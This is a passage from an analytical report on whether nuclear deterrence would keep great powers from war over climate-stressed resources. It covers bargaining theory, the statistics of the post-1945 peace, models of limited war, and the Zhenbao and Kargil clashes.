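| Nuclear war costs 100,000 | 50 | 100,000 | 0.05% |
| Nuclear war costs 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |

Doubling the value of the resource, or making victory nearly certain, still leaves a threshold of around 1 per cent. The argument's strength is that the harm from nuclear war is so large that a leader can be badly wrong about everything else and still be deterred. The threshold depends much more on how terrible the leader expects a nuclear war to be. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz (1990) called it misguided to believe that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon, and in 1981 he suggested that early use of very small warheads might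 stop a war from escalating. He may have been right, but a leader who agreed and therefore put the harm at 1,000 would accept ten times the risk.

The calculation also assumes that a single decision-maker suffers all the harm from a war. In practice, a cabinet or a general staff may decide, and leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. The political scientist Fearon (1995) considered this possibility very important but set it aside in his own analysis, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. The calculation treats the stakes as known and assumes that a country loses nothing by staying at peace, which would be wrong for a country already losing its harvests to climate change.

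The most important assumption is that the attacker judges the risk of escalation correctly, because even a severe penalty can fail to deter a leader who underestimates how likely it is. If the true chance of escalation is 2 per cent but she believes it is 0.2 per cent, she expects to gain 30 by attacking, when the true expected result is a loss of 150.

### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

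This calculation leaves out the other government, which could offer part of the resource to prevent the attack. Fearon argues that because both sides lose something in a war, there should always be some division of the resource that both would prefer to fighting. He therefore thinks an explanation of war must show why the two sides failed to reach such a deal, as well as why a state expected to gain from fighting.

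Let p be the attacker's chance of winning, and let a and d be the costs of war to the attacker and the defender, each as a share of the prize. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both will prefer peace whenever the attacker's share x satisfies

p − a < x < p + d.

In the example p is 0.7, and if war costs each side 20, then a and d are both 0.2. The attacker expects 50 from war and the defender expects 10, so both do better with any settlement that gives the attacker between 50 and 90 of the 100. If a drought doubles the value of the river to both sides while the cost of war stays the same, this range narrows to between 60 and 80 per cent but doesn't disappear. Governments can reach a settlement by dividing the water by volume or by season, or by paying each other for it. So a shortage by itself doesn't explain a war, and Fearon's two main explanations are about information and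 trust.

One reason two states may fail to reach a deal is that each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to lie about them. Suppose they are disputing something worth 100, and fighting would do each side damage worth 20. The defender privately believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, while the attacker believes its own chance is 70 per cent. The defender then expects 60 from fighting and the attacker expects 50. Those add up to 110, so no division of the 100 will satisfy both.

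States may not be able to learn how willing their rivals are to fight by talking to them. Fearon analysed a game in which one state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and the other privately knows how bad war would be for it. Letting the second state speak before the demand changed neither the demand nor the risk of war, because a state that dreaded war would talk as tough as one that did not.

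The second explanation is that two sides may fight because they can't trust each other to keep a deal, even if they agree on everything else. Fearon's main case is a rising power that would like to promise not to use its future strength to demand more. Nobody can hold it to that promise, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still can, even if it fears only worse terms later and not an invasion.

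The same problem arises when the disputed thing is a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some small islands from Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they believed Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a damaging war that both had probably wanted to avoid. Similarly, an upstream government can sincerely offer a fair share of a river, but once it controls a dam, its neighbour depends on its goodwill every dry season. Treaties with monitoring and outside arbitration help reduce this dependence, and they seem to keep water shortages from escalating.

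Fearon allowed for a third explanation, that some things cannot be divided, but found it less convincing. The political scientist Powell (2006) went further and argued that such cases are really problems of trust too. *War Is in the Error Term* accepts Fearon's conditions as necessary for war but argues that they are not sufficient. On that view, explaining why a particular crisis became a war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, we may be able to use theory to identify which climate disputes are dangerous, but not which of them would end in war.

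Nuclear weapons change the bargain by increasing what states stand to lose if they fail to agree. If the two overconfident states in the earlier example also faced a 0.5 per cent chance of a nuclear war in which each would lose 10,000, each would expect to lose another 50 by fighting. War would then be worth nothing to the attacker and 10 to the defender, so almost any division of the river would satisfy both. In Fearon's game, too, the risk of war falls to zero when the state making the demand would lose enough by fighting.

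The same fear also makes both sides willing to accept bad deals, but it doesn't determine which side will get one. A government that seems less afraid can demand more. Jervis thought that the more one studied the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the more it looked like a compromise rather than an American victory, and that Kennedy had been willing to make some concessions rather than use force.

### Why retaliate at all?

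An old objection to deterrence is that a sensible leader would not retaliate after a nuclear strike, because retaliating would gain nothing and might provoke the enemy to fire its remaining warheads. If the attacker expects this restraint, the threat of retaliation will not deter the attack.

Waltz answered that deterrence depends on the attacker's decision rather than the victim's. An attacker has to bet its survival on the victim's restraint, and it can't be sure of that restraint because the victim may retaliate out of anger, or because officers carry out standing orders. In the worked example, the attacker gives up if it sees even a one-in-two-hundred chance of retaliation. A threat with a one-in-fifty chance of being carried out would be weak in ordinary life, but that chance is four times what deterrence needs here.

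The economist Thomas Schelling gave a deeper answer, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Nobody will believe a government that threatens to destroy the world over a dam, but it can credibly threaten to fight back with conventional forces. Everyone knows that a war between nuclear-armed states may then turn nuclear through a local commander's decision, a misread radar screen or an attack too close to a missile base. The threat therefore doesn't require anyone to decide in advance to start a suicidal nuclear war. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, applied this idea to the trip wire, a small force stationed where an invader must hit it. He thought it was a mistake to ask simply whether the Russians expected a trip wire to work, because they faced a range of probabilities.

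Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990) models a crisis as a contest in which two states take turns raising the risk of a disaster that neither wants, until one gives way. Each has a limit, the greatest risk it would run rather than back down. Suppose an attacker values a river at 100 and counts disaster as a loss of 10,000. Its limit is 100 ÷ 10,100, or about 1 per cent. If the river is worth 300 to the country that drinks from it, that country's limit is about 3 per cent. If both knew these limits, the attacker would give way at once. Crises happen because neither side knows the other's limit, and the state that cares more can still back down first.

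This makes the threat credible, but only because the danger is real, so a state that relies on it will sometimes run a risk of nuclear war. Finding out how often such risks have come close to disaster requires evidence about crises and accidents rather than theory.

### Allies and disputed ground

Threatening nuclear retaliation to protect an ally, called extended deterrence, is less credible than threatening it to protect one's own country. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that countries commonly expect each other to defend their homelands, even when the fight is hopeless. When Churchill promised that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had calculated whether it was worth it. But an enemy does suspect a country of making that calculation before defending someone else's territory. Once Soviet bombs could reach American cities, Europeans began to wonder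 whether the United States would risk New York to defend them. Waltz thought this doubt was the main reason Britain kept its nuclear force and France built one.

He still believed that extended deterrence was easier than it looked, provided the attacker could see that the protector regarded the interest as vital and the threat came from outside the ally, not from its own factions. Western Europe met both conditions, since the Americans cared more about it than the Soviets did. In August 2026 War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, published an argument for applying Schelling's idea to Taiwan, where many doubt that the United States would fight a nuclear-armed China. Taiwan is a harder case than Western Europe because China claims the island and may well care about it more than the Americans do.

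The same difficulty arises in most of the places where climate change could matter. Waltz wrote, "Where territorial claims are shadowy and disputed, deterrent writs do not run." His example was Israel, which he did not expect to risk national suicide to keep Hebron or Mount Hermon. The high Himalayan border between China and India, parts of the Arctic seabed and the fishing grounds of the South China Sea are all disputed in this sense. By Waltz's argument, nuclear weapons protect Beijing and Delhi well but a glacier on the disputed border poorly. Schelling's argument applies somewhat more widely, since even a fight over a glacier could escalate out of control, but an attacker may reasonably think the risk is low enough to accept.

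### Did nuclear weapons end great-power competition?

The nuclear revolution thesis holds that second-strike forces have changed how great powers deal with each other, not only how they fight. In its strongest form, it implies that powers with these forces should stop racing for weapons and worry less about who controls which territory. The Cold War superpowers did neither. In 1981 Waltz counted about ten thousand American strategic warheads and six thousand Soviet ones, and argued that the difference made nobody safer. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in the 1960s, had at various times wanted to be able to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and at least half of Soviet industry. Waltz called such requirements "absurdly high".

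Waltz thought governments were simply mistaken to keep competing for nuclear advantage, but his critics think the governments may have understood their situation better than he did. One critic, writing for the Hoover Institution, objects that Brodie's volume based a whole doctrine on the destruction of two cities, and says a bomb that flattens a lightly built town may do little to a hardened target. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States was coming close to being able to destroy Russia's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), they argued that a secure arsenal is hard to build and can become insecure again as sensors and missiles improve. If they are right, states have good reason to keep competing, because those that fall behind could lose their ability to retaliate.

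Waltz's partial answer was that an attacker cannot be sure of destroying every enemy weapon. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that it could destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not promise to destroy them all. In the worked example, even a first strike with a 99 per cent chance of destroying every enemy weapon leaves a 1 per cent chance of retaliation, twice what the attacker would accept to gain the resource. The answer is weaker in a crisis where a leader thinks the enemy is about to fire anyway, because she then expects an attack even if she does not strike.

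The critics could be right about competition even if a climate war is unlikely. *A Primer on Analyzing Nuclear Competitions* (2019) describes great-power competition as a contest over decades that ranges between conflict and cooperation, and rivals may cooperate on one issue while competing on another. Fear of retaliation might therefore keep China and India from a major war while they go on building dams, roads and missile bases against each other. But if some of that building is meant to threaten the other side's second-strike force, it also weakens the first premise of the case for deterrence. India has more reason to worry about this than China does because its arsenal is much smaller.

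## What the record since 1945 shows

Since 1945 no two great powers have fought a full-scale war while both had nuclear weapons. China fought in the Korean War, which ended in 1953, but did not test its first bomb until 1964. The 1999 Kargil fighting between India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, was a war by researchers' usual standard of at least 1,000 combatant deaths, but Pakistan is not a great power.

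The historian Francis Gavin reduces nuclear history to three data points, "two, nine, and zero": two bombs used, nine states that own them, and no nuclear wars. Scoblic (2023), in *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable*, a study for the think tank New America, quotes him to show how little there is to learn from. This report's question also covers conventional war, because two great powers could in principle have fought a long one without using the bomb. Nobody disputes that they have not done so since 1945, but there is disagreement over whether nuclear weapons are the reason.

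### The Pentagon's chart of war deaths

The US defence department's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of American nuclear policy, included a bar chart of the share of the world's population killed in war in successive periods since 1600, with a very low bar after 1945. The text credited American nuclear weapons with helping to deter aggression, and linked the absence of great-power conflict to a "dramatic and sustained reduction" in deaths from war. The Washington Post's fact-checker called the chart "tortured" and "highly misleading", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What is US nuclear policy, exactly?* (2018).

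*Wartime Fatalities in the Nuclear Era* (2022) traces the chart's design to a 1990s drawing, decorated with a cartoon infantryman, that American officials and strategists copied for two decades. The researchers asked the department's historians for the data behind the 2018 version and tried to rebuild it, but could not. The department's percentages for the twentieth century were well below any that the named sources would produce, and the artist had drawn the last bar at under 0.3 per cent but labelled it 0.4.

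The chart's unequal bar widths are a bigger problem than its data. The early bars each cover a century and the later ones much shorter periods, and each bar shows all the deaths in its period divided by the population at one time. Suppose that war killed 0.01 per cent of humanity every year from 1600 onwards. A hundred-year bar would stand at 1 per cent and a fifty-year bar at 0.5 per cent, so the chart would show war deaths halving even though the annual rate had stayed the same. When the analysts plotted deaths year by year, the decades since 1945 looked far better than the first half of the twentieth century, but similar to long stretches before the First World War and slightly worse than some of them.

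Even a well-made chart of deaths in all wars would not show whether the great powers had stayed at peace. It would include deaths in civil wars and in other wars that no great power fought, so the total could rise while Washington and Moscow stayed at peace, or fall for reasons such as better battlefield medicine. *Gambling On History*, from the Washington watchdog group POGO, adds that fast population growth shrinks the percentage of people killed even if the number of dead stays the same.

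### Other reasons for the peace

The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the period "the long peace" in 1986 and listed the bomb as only one of several causes. With two dominant powers, no defection by a smaller ally could upset the balance. The United States and the Soviet Union were far apart and hardly depended on each other's goods, so they had few direct quarrels. Spy satellites made it harder to prepare a surprise attack. The two governments also learned unwritten rules, such as staying out of each other's sphere of influence.

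Much of that list doesn't apply to the pairs of states in climate scenarios. China and India share a disputed border and rivers, and China and the United States trade heavily. The two-power world ended in 1991 and no great-power war followed. This counts only a little against the idea, shared by Waltz, that having only two dominant states kept the peace, because for the next two decades no other state came close to matching American power.

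In 1988 the political scientist John Mueller argued that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the peace. He reasoned that leaders who had lived through the Second World War did not need the bomb to know that another such war would ruin them, and that the two main victors, the United States and the Soviet Union, were fairly content with what they had. He compared conventional world war to jumping from a fifth-floor window and nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor one, since the higher jump is more horrible to imagine but people who enjoy life are unlikely to make either.

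The obvious objection to Mueller's argument is that Europe's leaders remembered the First World War very well in 1939 and still went to war. Mueller replied that Hitler was close to being the only one who wanted another war. That is fair as history, but one such leader was enough to start it. Hitler could also hope for a quick victory, and he won one in France in 1940. Leaders facing a second-strike nuclear force have almost no such hope. So it seems too strong to call nuclear weapons irrelevant, though Mueller may well be right that the superpowers would have avoided war most of the time without them. His explanation also fits a warming world poorly, because it relies on governments being content with what they have, and a government that is losing its rivers is no longer content.

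Another explanation is the nuclear taboo, a shared sense that using these weapons is unthinkable. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald pointed out that American leaders refrained from using the bomb even in wars where the enemy could not have retaliated in kind, so fear of retaliation cannot be the whole reason. The taboo explains why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945, but not why great powers have avoided conventional war. A very strong taboo would make such a war more likely, because leaders who were sure the enemy would never use its warheads would not be deterred by them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 although they had good reason to think it had the bomb.

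Trade cannot explain the American-Soviet peace, because the two countries traded little. Alliances are a better candidate, but their effect is hard to measure. Campbell (2019), in *Appraising the Causal Effect of Alliances on Conflict*, notes that scholars widely accept that alliances deter attacks, but that most of their studies treat alliances as if states formed them at random. States join alliances partly because they expect trouble, so danger helps cause alliances as well as being affected by them. This problem recurs in nearly all the statistics on this subject. The effect of alliances is also hard to separate from that of nuclear weapons, since America's allies in Europe and Asia rely on its arsenal.

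Scoblic thinks fear of nuclear war may have kept the superpowers from fighting each other, but that they may also have been lucky, and he doubts that anyone can measure how much each contributed. He is scathing about specialists who think they know. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, events that political experts rated as certain happened only 80 per cent of the time. Several crises and false alarms could have ended differently, so luck has probably played some part.

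### The zero in the data

Statistical studies of whether nuclear weapons prevent war compare pairs of states year by year. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) found that military disputes and war were both more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war fell sharply, although such pairs took more risks in smaller disputes.

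Bell and Miller, two political scientists then at MIT, reran his analysis in the same journal in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). His results had implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war than other pairs. Bell and Miller used more suitable methods and found no significant difference. They blamed the earlier figure on a computational error.

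To see how a number like that can arise, look at the raw counts. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, reprints them from Rauchhaus's data. Pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons supplied 805 yearly observations and no wars. All other pairs supplied 454,814 observations and 62 wars, or about one war in 7,300 observations. A standard model of such data is

ln(odds of war) = α + βx,

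where x is 1 if both states have the bomb and 0 otherwise. The computer looks for the β that makes the observed data most probable. A negative β means that nuclear pairs fight less, and the odds of war are multiplied by e to the power β, so a reduction of 2.7 million times corresponds to a β of about −14.8.

Because the nuclear group had no wars, making β more negative always fits the data slightly better. No value is best, so the program stops at an arbitrary one. Statisticians call this separation. The table gives the expected number of wars in the 805 nuclear observations under different assumptions, starting from the rate for other pairs.

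| Assumed effect when both states have the bomb | Expected wars in 805 observations | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| War 10 times more likely | 1.1 | 33% |
| No effect | 0.11 | 90% |
| War 10 times less likely | 0.011 | 99% |
| War 2.7 million times less likely | 0.00000004 | Almost 100% |

If nuclear weapons had no effect, we would still expect to see no wars nine times out of ten. From these data we can hardly tell a large protective effect from none, and we cannot even rule out that nuclear weapons make war several times more likely. Bell and Miller's finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that there is no difference, because a test on so few observations could scarcely have found a significant one.

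The usual correction for separation makes the problem worse. It in effect adds half an observation to each of the four counts, which are war and no war for pairs where both sides have the bomb, and war and no war for all other pairs. Adding half a war to 454,814 observations barely changes the rate of war, but adding half a war to 805 raises it a lot, so nuclear pairs appear about four and a half times more likely to go to war than other pairs. Beiser-McGrath, working from rounded rates, puts the figure at six. He prefers a method that starts by assuming that very large effects in either direction are unlikely, which keeps the estimate in the same direction as the data. When he tried that method on a similar problem, economic sanctions and war, the result mostly reproduced the starting assumption because the data held so little information.

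Adding one real war would have a bigger effect than adding the imaginary half. Rauchhaus's data contain no war between two nuclear-armed states, so they don't count Kargil as one. Including Kargil raises the rate for nuclear pairs to 1 in 805, about nine times the rate for all other pairs. Whether nuclear pairs appear more or less prone to war therefore depends on whether Kargil counts as a war. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, point out that Powell treated Kargil as a low-level conflict, even though it reached the 1,000 deaths that normally define a war. Neither choice is wrong, but a conclusion that depends on it is weak.

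### Comparing like with like

The 454,814 other observations are a poor comparison in any case, because most are of pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about and could barely reach each other. Bailo and Goldsmith question whether the model's prediction for a nuclear-armed Botswana and Costa Rica matters, yet this kind of analysis gives that pair as much weight as India and Pakistan.

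On a conflict scale that reaches 7 for the most serious cases, non-nuclear pairs of states averaged 0.01 from 1954 to 2010, and nuclear pairs averaged 0.25. India and Pakistan averaged 3.54, while the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, averaged 1.00. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no recorded conflict, including Britain and France. States that acquire nuclear weapons tend to have enemies, which is often why they acquire them. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Sanaei, 2021) names this as one of the two main obstacles in the field, along with the small number of cases.

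This changes how surprising it is to find no wars in the 805 observations of nuclear pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that without nuclear weapons these pairs would have been 25 times as prone to war as the average pair. Then we should have expected 2.7 wars, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 6 per cent. On that assumption the record is decent evidence for deterrence. But nobody knows whether 25 is the right multiple, and Bell and Miller have listed reasons why these pairs might fight less than their hostility suggests. A conventional war between great powers is very destructive, and most nuclear-armed states don't border each other, though China and India do.

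Bailo and Goldsmith sought a fairer comparison by using synthetic control, which combines several pairs of states into an artificial pair that resembles, for example, China and India before both had the bomb. To test whether nuclear weapons had increased conventional fighting, they compared the later conflicts of India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States with those of their artificial counterparts. They found the expected increase in only one of the three pairs. The method cannot measure an effect on full-scale war, though, because none of the pairs has had enough wars to compare.

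*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh 2023) challenged another result from Bell and Miller's 2015 article, which found more low-level conflict between pairs of states when only one state had nuclear weapons. The apparent reason was that a newly nuclear state takes an interest in places it had ignored and quarrels with countries it had never fought. Suh objected that Bell and Miller had included every pair of states and pooled all the pairs and years as if they differed only in the variables measured. With methods that allowed for other differences between pairs, the emboldening effect became much less reliable. The deterrent effect held up, as states with nuclear weapons were less likely to be the target of a military dispute.

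That is the best statistical support for deterrence so far, but it concerns military disputes, few of which become wars. The attackers that nuclear weapons discourage also include states that have none. The finding makes it more plausible that fear of retaliation affects governments in general, but it does not measure how much that fear reduces the risk of full-scale war between, for example, China and India.

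Sanaei's own study may explain why results on the effect of simply having nuclear weapons are inconsistent. He argued that an arsenal deters because it might be used without the leaders' permission, and he built an index of that risk for each nuclear-armed state. States with riskier arsenals were targets of fewer disputes after the Second World War. When challenged, they were also less likely to respond with force, presumably because their leaders feared losing control. This fits Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance."

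Civilian control of the military may also matter. Asghar (2025), in *Nuclear weapons and interstate conflict behavior*, argues that nuclear weapons make states readier to start conflicts by increasing their capacity, but that whether states become more aggressive in practice depends on how far civilians control the military. The evidence is only suggestive, and the example is Pakistan from 1972 to 2010, where generals twice took power. An average effect across all nuclear-armed states would hide such a difference, as would a forecast that assumed governments along the Indus or the Himalayan border would stay the same for the next fifty years.

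Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think earlier studies disagreed because they overlooked indirect conflict, in which two states fight through other parties, for instance by arming opposite sides in a civil war. When they added a measure of it to the usual data, they found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to fight this way, as Russia and the United States did in Syria. This doesn't show that nuclear weapons caused the indirect fighting, since states hostile enough to acquire them may also be more inclined to arm each other's enemies.

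### How long is a long peace?

All of these studies compare pairs of states. Another approach is to test whether the years since 1945 have been unusually peaceful, regardless of which states have nuclear weapons.

The difficulty is that wars vary enormously in size. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, examined the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in a standard dataset. The smallest killed 1,000 combatants and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Above about 7,000 deaths, the sizes fit a power law, a pattern in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to

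x^(−1.53).

Distributions like this have no stable average, because rare, very large values dominate the total. Clauset compares them with height. If American heights followed a power law with today's average, 180 million people would be about 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people one by one could meet a great many short people before reaching a giant.

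New wars began about once every two years throughout the period, at times that looked random. Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter by deaths, more than about 26,600. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could explain the drop, he kept the real starting dates of all 95 wars, gave each a size drawn at random from the whole list, and repeated this many times. In 62 per cent of these simulations, there was a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1939. The violent period from 1914 to 1939, with ten large wars, was less typical, but 11 per cent of the simulations had one as violent.

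If the quieter pattern continued, it would take about another hundred years to distinguish it statistically from chance. Even with no large wars anywhere after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. In an interview in Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset put the wait at 100 to 140 years and said a model that included who fought and why might shorten it.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, came to a similar view from a much longer record of 565 conflicts over two thousand years, including civil wars and the killings under Stalin and Mao. Conflicts with more than 5 million dead came 93 years apart on average. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a gap as long as the 81 years since 1945 is about 42 per cent. They also argue that the average death toll in the records is too low because the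 worst possible war has not happened yet. For conflicts with more than 145,000 dead, adjusted to today's population, they estimated a true average of about 37 million deaths, twice the recorded one. Deterrence could make great-power wars rarer but far worse when they happen, and counting peaceful years would measure only the first effect.

Both studies pool wars of every kind, however, and the long peace is a claim about great powers. On an ordinary count, the great powers of the day fought one another in six wars in the 130 years after 1815: the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, and the two world wars. That is about one every 22 years. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without one is between 2 and 3 per cent. Counting Korea as a great-power war and starting from 1953 raises the chance only to 3 or 4 per cent. So great-power war does seem to have become less frequent.

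The size and duration of the change are much less certain. Four of those six wars fell within eighteen years, and the European powers then avoided fighting each other for more than four decades before 1914, so long gaps can occur when wars cluster. By the usual 5 per cent standard, 81 years without such a war rule out only rates higher than about one every 27 years. A true rate of one every 30 or 40 years would fit the record and would be alarming over the period in which climate change will do most of its damage. How long the absence of great-power war lasts also depends on its cause. If the memory of 1945 produced it, it should be fading by now, but if second-strike forces did, it may last as long as they do.

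### Conflicts between states since 2023

Clauset's data stop in 2003. For recent conflicts, most researchers use the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which counts a conflict between two states once fighting has killed 25 people in a year. *UCDP* (2026) reports eight such conflicts in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. It also counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state, another record, and 13 of them killed at least 1,000 people in battle. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for at least 94,700 battle deaths, about 62 per cent of the world's total that year.

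Other counts are lower but move in the same direction. SIPRI's yearbook shows interstate conflicts rising from three in 2024 to six in 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *SIPRI Yearbook 2026* (2026).

In several of these conflicts, only one side had nuclear weapons, as in Russia's war on Ukraine and Israel's conflicts with Iran and Syria. This is at least consistent with Rauchhaus's finding about such pairs. PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, also lists clashes between Afghanistan and Pakistan and between Thailand and Cambodia. None of the conflicts that Uppsala and PRIO name was between great powers, and only the one between India and Pakistan was between two nuclear-armed states.

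## Limited fighting between nuclear-armed states

India and Pakistan fought each other in 1999 and again in 2025, when both had nuclear weapons. Those conflicts cast some doubt on the third premise of the case for deterrence, that fear of retaliation prevents limited fighting or at least keeps it limited. Some strategists believe that nuclear weapons make small wars more likely. In 1954 the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued that by making full-scale war less likely, the hydrogen bomb made local aggression more likely, as Krepon recounts in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*.

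### Two opposing mechanisms

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the argument, known as the stability-instability paradox, its standard form in 1965. He held that the more stable the balance is at the level of all-out nuclear war, the less stable it becomes at lower levels of violence, because safety from all-out war makes limited fighting less risky. If both countries on the river have weapons that no first strike could destroy, starting a nuclear war would be suicide for either government, and each knows that the other sees this. The downstream prime minister can then send troops to the dam without much fear of nuclear retaliation. Snyder thought the Soviet Union could get away with a range of "minor ventures" for this reason. President Eisenhower's government had threatened massive nuclear retaliation partly to discourage such ventures, but American officials soon shelved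 the doctrine because the Soviet Union could retaliate massively too, so nobody would believe the threat.

The opposing argument is that any fighting between nuclear-armed states could turn nuclear, and this risk restrains both sides. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope on which people can stand with some risk of slipping. The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon* adds a thick fog, so that a government learns how steep the slope is only by walking further down it. Jervis restated the stability-instability paradox in 1984 but doubted that it makes conventional war more likely, because a challenger could not be sure of keeping the situation under control.

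Both mechanisms can operate at once if the risk depends on how much force a state uses. Suppose, as before, that a nuclear war would mean a loss of 10,000. A raid on the dam has an expected gain of 10, and the prime minister thinks it has one chance in 2,000 of ending in nuclear war. The expected loss is 5, so the raid is still worthwhile. A full invasion has an expected gain of 50, but if its chance of turning nuclear is one in 50, the expected loss is 200 and she does not invade. Theorists disagree about how the risk rises, and about what happens to it when arsenals become safer from attack.

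### What the models predict

Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, assume that governments start nuclear wars on purpose. In their model, either of two states can begin a conventional war, and each can then launch a nuclear first strike. A conventional war happens only if one state prefers it to the status quo and both would rather fight it than strike first. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a government expects 50 from conventional fighting. If b is the chance that its first strike succeeds, then the strike is worth

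100b − 10,000(1 − b).

If b, the chance that a first strike disarms the opponent, is 99.9 per cent, striking is worth about 90, so the government would strike. Its opponent foresees this and wants to fire before it loses its weapons. Both governments can see that a conventional war would turn nuclear, so neither starts one. If b is 90 per cent, striking is worth −910, so neither government would strike and a conventional war becomes safe to begin. More secure second-strike forces therefore make conventional fighting more likely. With these numbers, the change comes when b is about 99.5 per cent, so a country whose arsenal is already fairly safe gains no further freedom to fight by adding submarines.

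Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, assumes that nuclear risk grows with the force a challenger uses. More force improves the challenger's chances if the war stays conventional but makes a nuclear disaster more likely. Powell calls the balance less stable when this trade-off is sharper. Large attacks then become rarer and small ones more common, because a weak challenger knows that its stronger opponent will not risk responding with full strength. His main example is Pakistan, which he thinks can risk small attacks because India is afraid to use its larger army.

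Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, makes the risk depend on how long the fighting lasts, since a longer war gives more time for accidents and for attacks that hit command systems. Evenly matched armies fight longest. If p is the defender's chance of winning, n is the rate at which the fighting turns nuclear and α governs how quickly it ends conventionally, the chance of a nuclear exchange is

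n ÷ (n + α ÷ (p(1 − p))).

If that chance is 2 per cent in an even fight, it falls to about 0.7 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning. A government that fears nuclear war may therefore use more force to finish quickly. Schram cites the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, which crushed the revolution in eight days, and India's move in 2019 to end Kashmir's special status, when it sent in at least 40,000 extra soldiers and police. Pakistan's prime minister, pressed to respond, asked whether he should go to war with India. Schram concedes that governments have many reasons to end a revolution quickly.

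If secure weapons reduce the pressure to fire early, they should also lower the risks that Powell and Schram describe. The models then predict the following when second-strike forces become more secure:

| Model | What makes a war turn nuclear | Small attacks | Large conventional war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroenig and Trager | A government chooses to strike first | More likely | More likely |
| Powell | Risk rises with the force used | Less likely | More likely |
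| Schram | Risk rises with the length of the fighting | Less likely to go unopposed when neither side values the prize much | More likely |

The last column poses a problem for the case for deterrence, whose first premise is that both sides can retaliate after any first strike. The more certain that retaliation is, the less a government has to fear from a large conventional war. None of the models shows how big this effect is, and a state with secure nuclear weapons may still have far more to fear from such a war than a state without them.

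### Zhenbao and Kargil

The closest precedent for a border war between nuclear-armed great powers is the fighting between the Soviet Union and China in 1969. It began over Zhenbao (Damansky in Russian), an island in the Ussuri river. The island was little over a mile long, uninhabited, and under water for much of the year, according to a book passage reprinted in Far Outliers' *Interpreting Sino-Soviet Border Clashes, 1969* (2010). People on both sides now largely agree that China's leaders planned the clash, according to The National Interest's *In 1969, Russia and China Nearly Went to Nuclear War*. A Soviet counterattack and another clash in Xinjiang that August caused serious casualties.

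Soviet leaders then seriously considered a nuclear strike on China, according to the Hoover Institution. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2001) show that American officials speculated that Moscow might attack China's nuclear facilities. Chinese leaders believed the threats. By October they had left Beijing, and they put China's nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). Talks reopened that month and ended the crisis, although the two governments did not settle the border for more than a decade.

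China had tested its first nuclear bomb only five years earlier. Kroenig and Trager's model implies that a country so exposed to a first strike would avoid conventional fighting, yet China started it. Powell's model, in which the weaker side begins small fights when the balance is unstable, fits better. The fighting did stay small, which supports the weaker form of the third premise, but it took nuclear threats and an evacuated capital to end it. The risk the two governments ran could not be judged from the value of the island, which was a swamp. China's leaders presumably cared more about showing that they would not back down than about the land itself.

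In 1998 the political scientist Devin Hagerty, quoted by Krepon, said he knew of no law in international relations more ironclad than that "nuclear weapon states do not fight wars with one another". India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons that year. In 1999 Pakistani forces occupied heights above Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, and more than 1,000 people died before the fighting ended. India fought to recover the heights but did not cross the line. An Indian government committee later concluded that Pakistan had exploited the room for fighting below a certain threshold.

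Scholars disagree about why India held back. Its army chief said the government wanted international support, and the political scientist Paul Kapur accepts that explanation. Sumit Ganguly, another political scientist, points out that the Indian public was angry, an election was near, and the government had few qualms about using force. He concludes that Pakistan's bomb must have been the main restraint. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot settle the question. Ganguly's reasoning is somewhat persuasive, but he infers the motive by ruling out others, and leaders can have more than one motive at once.

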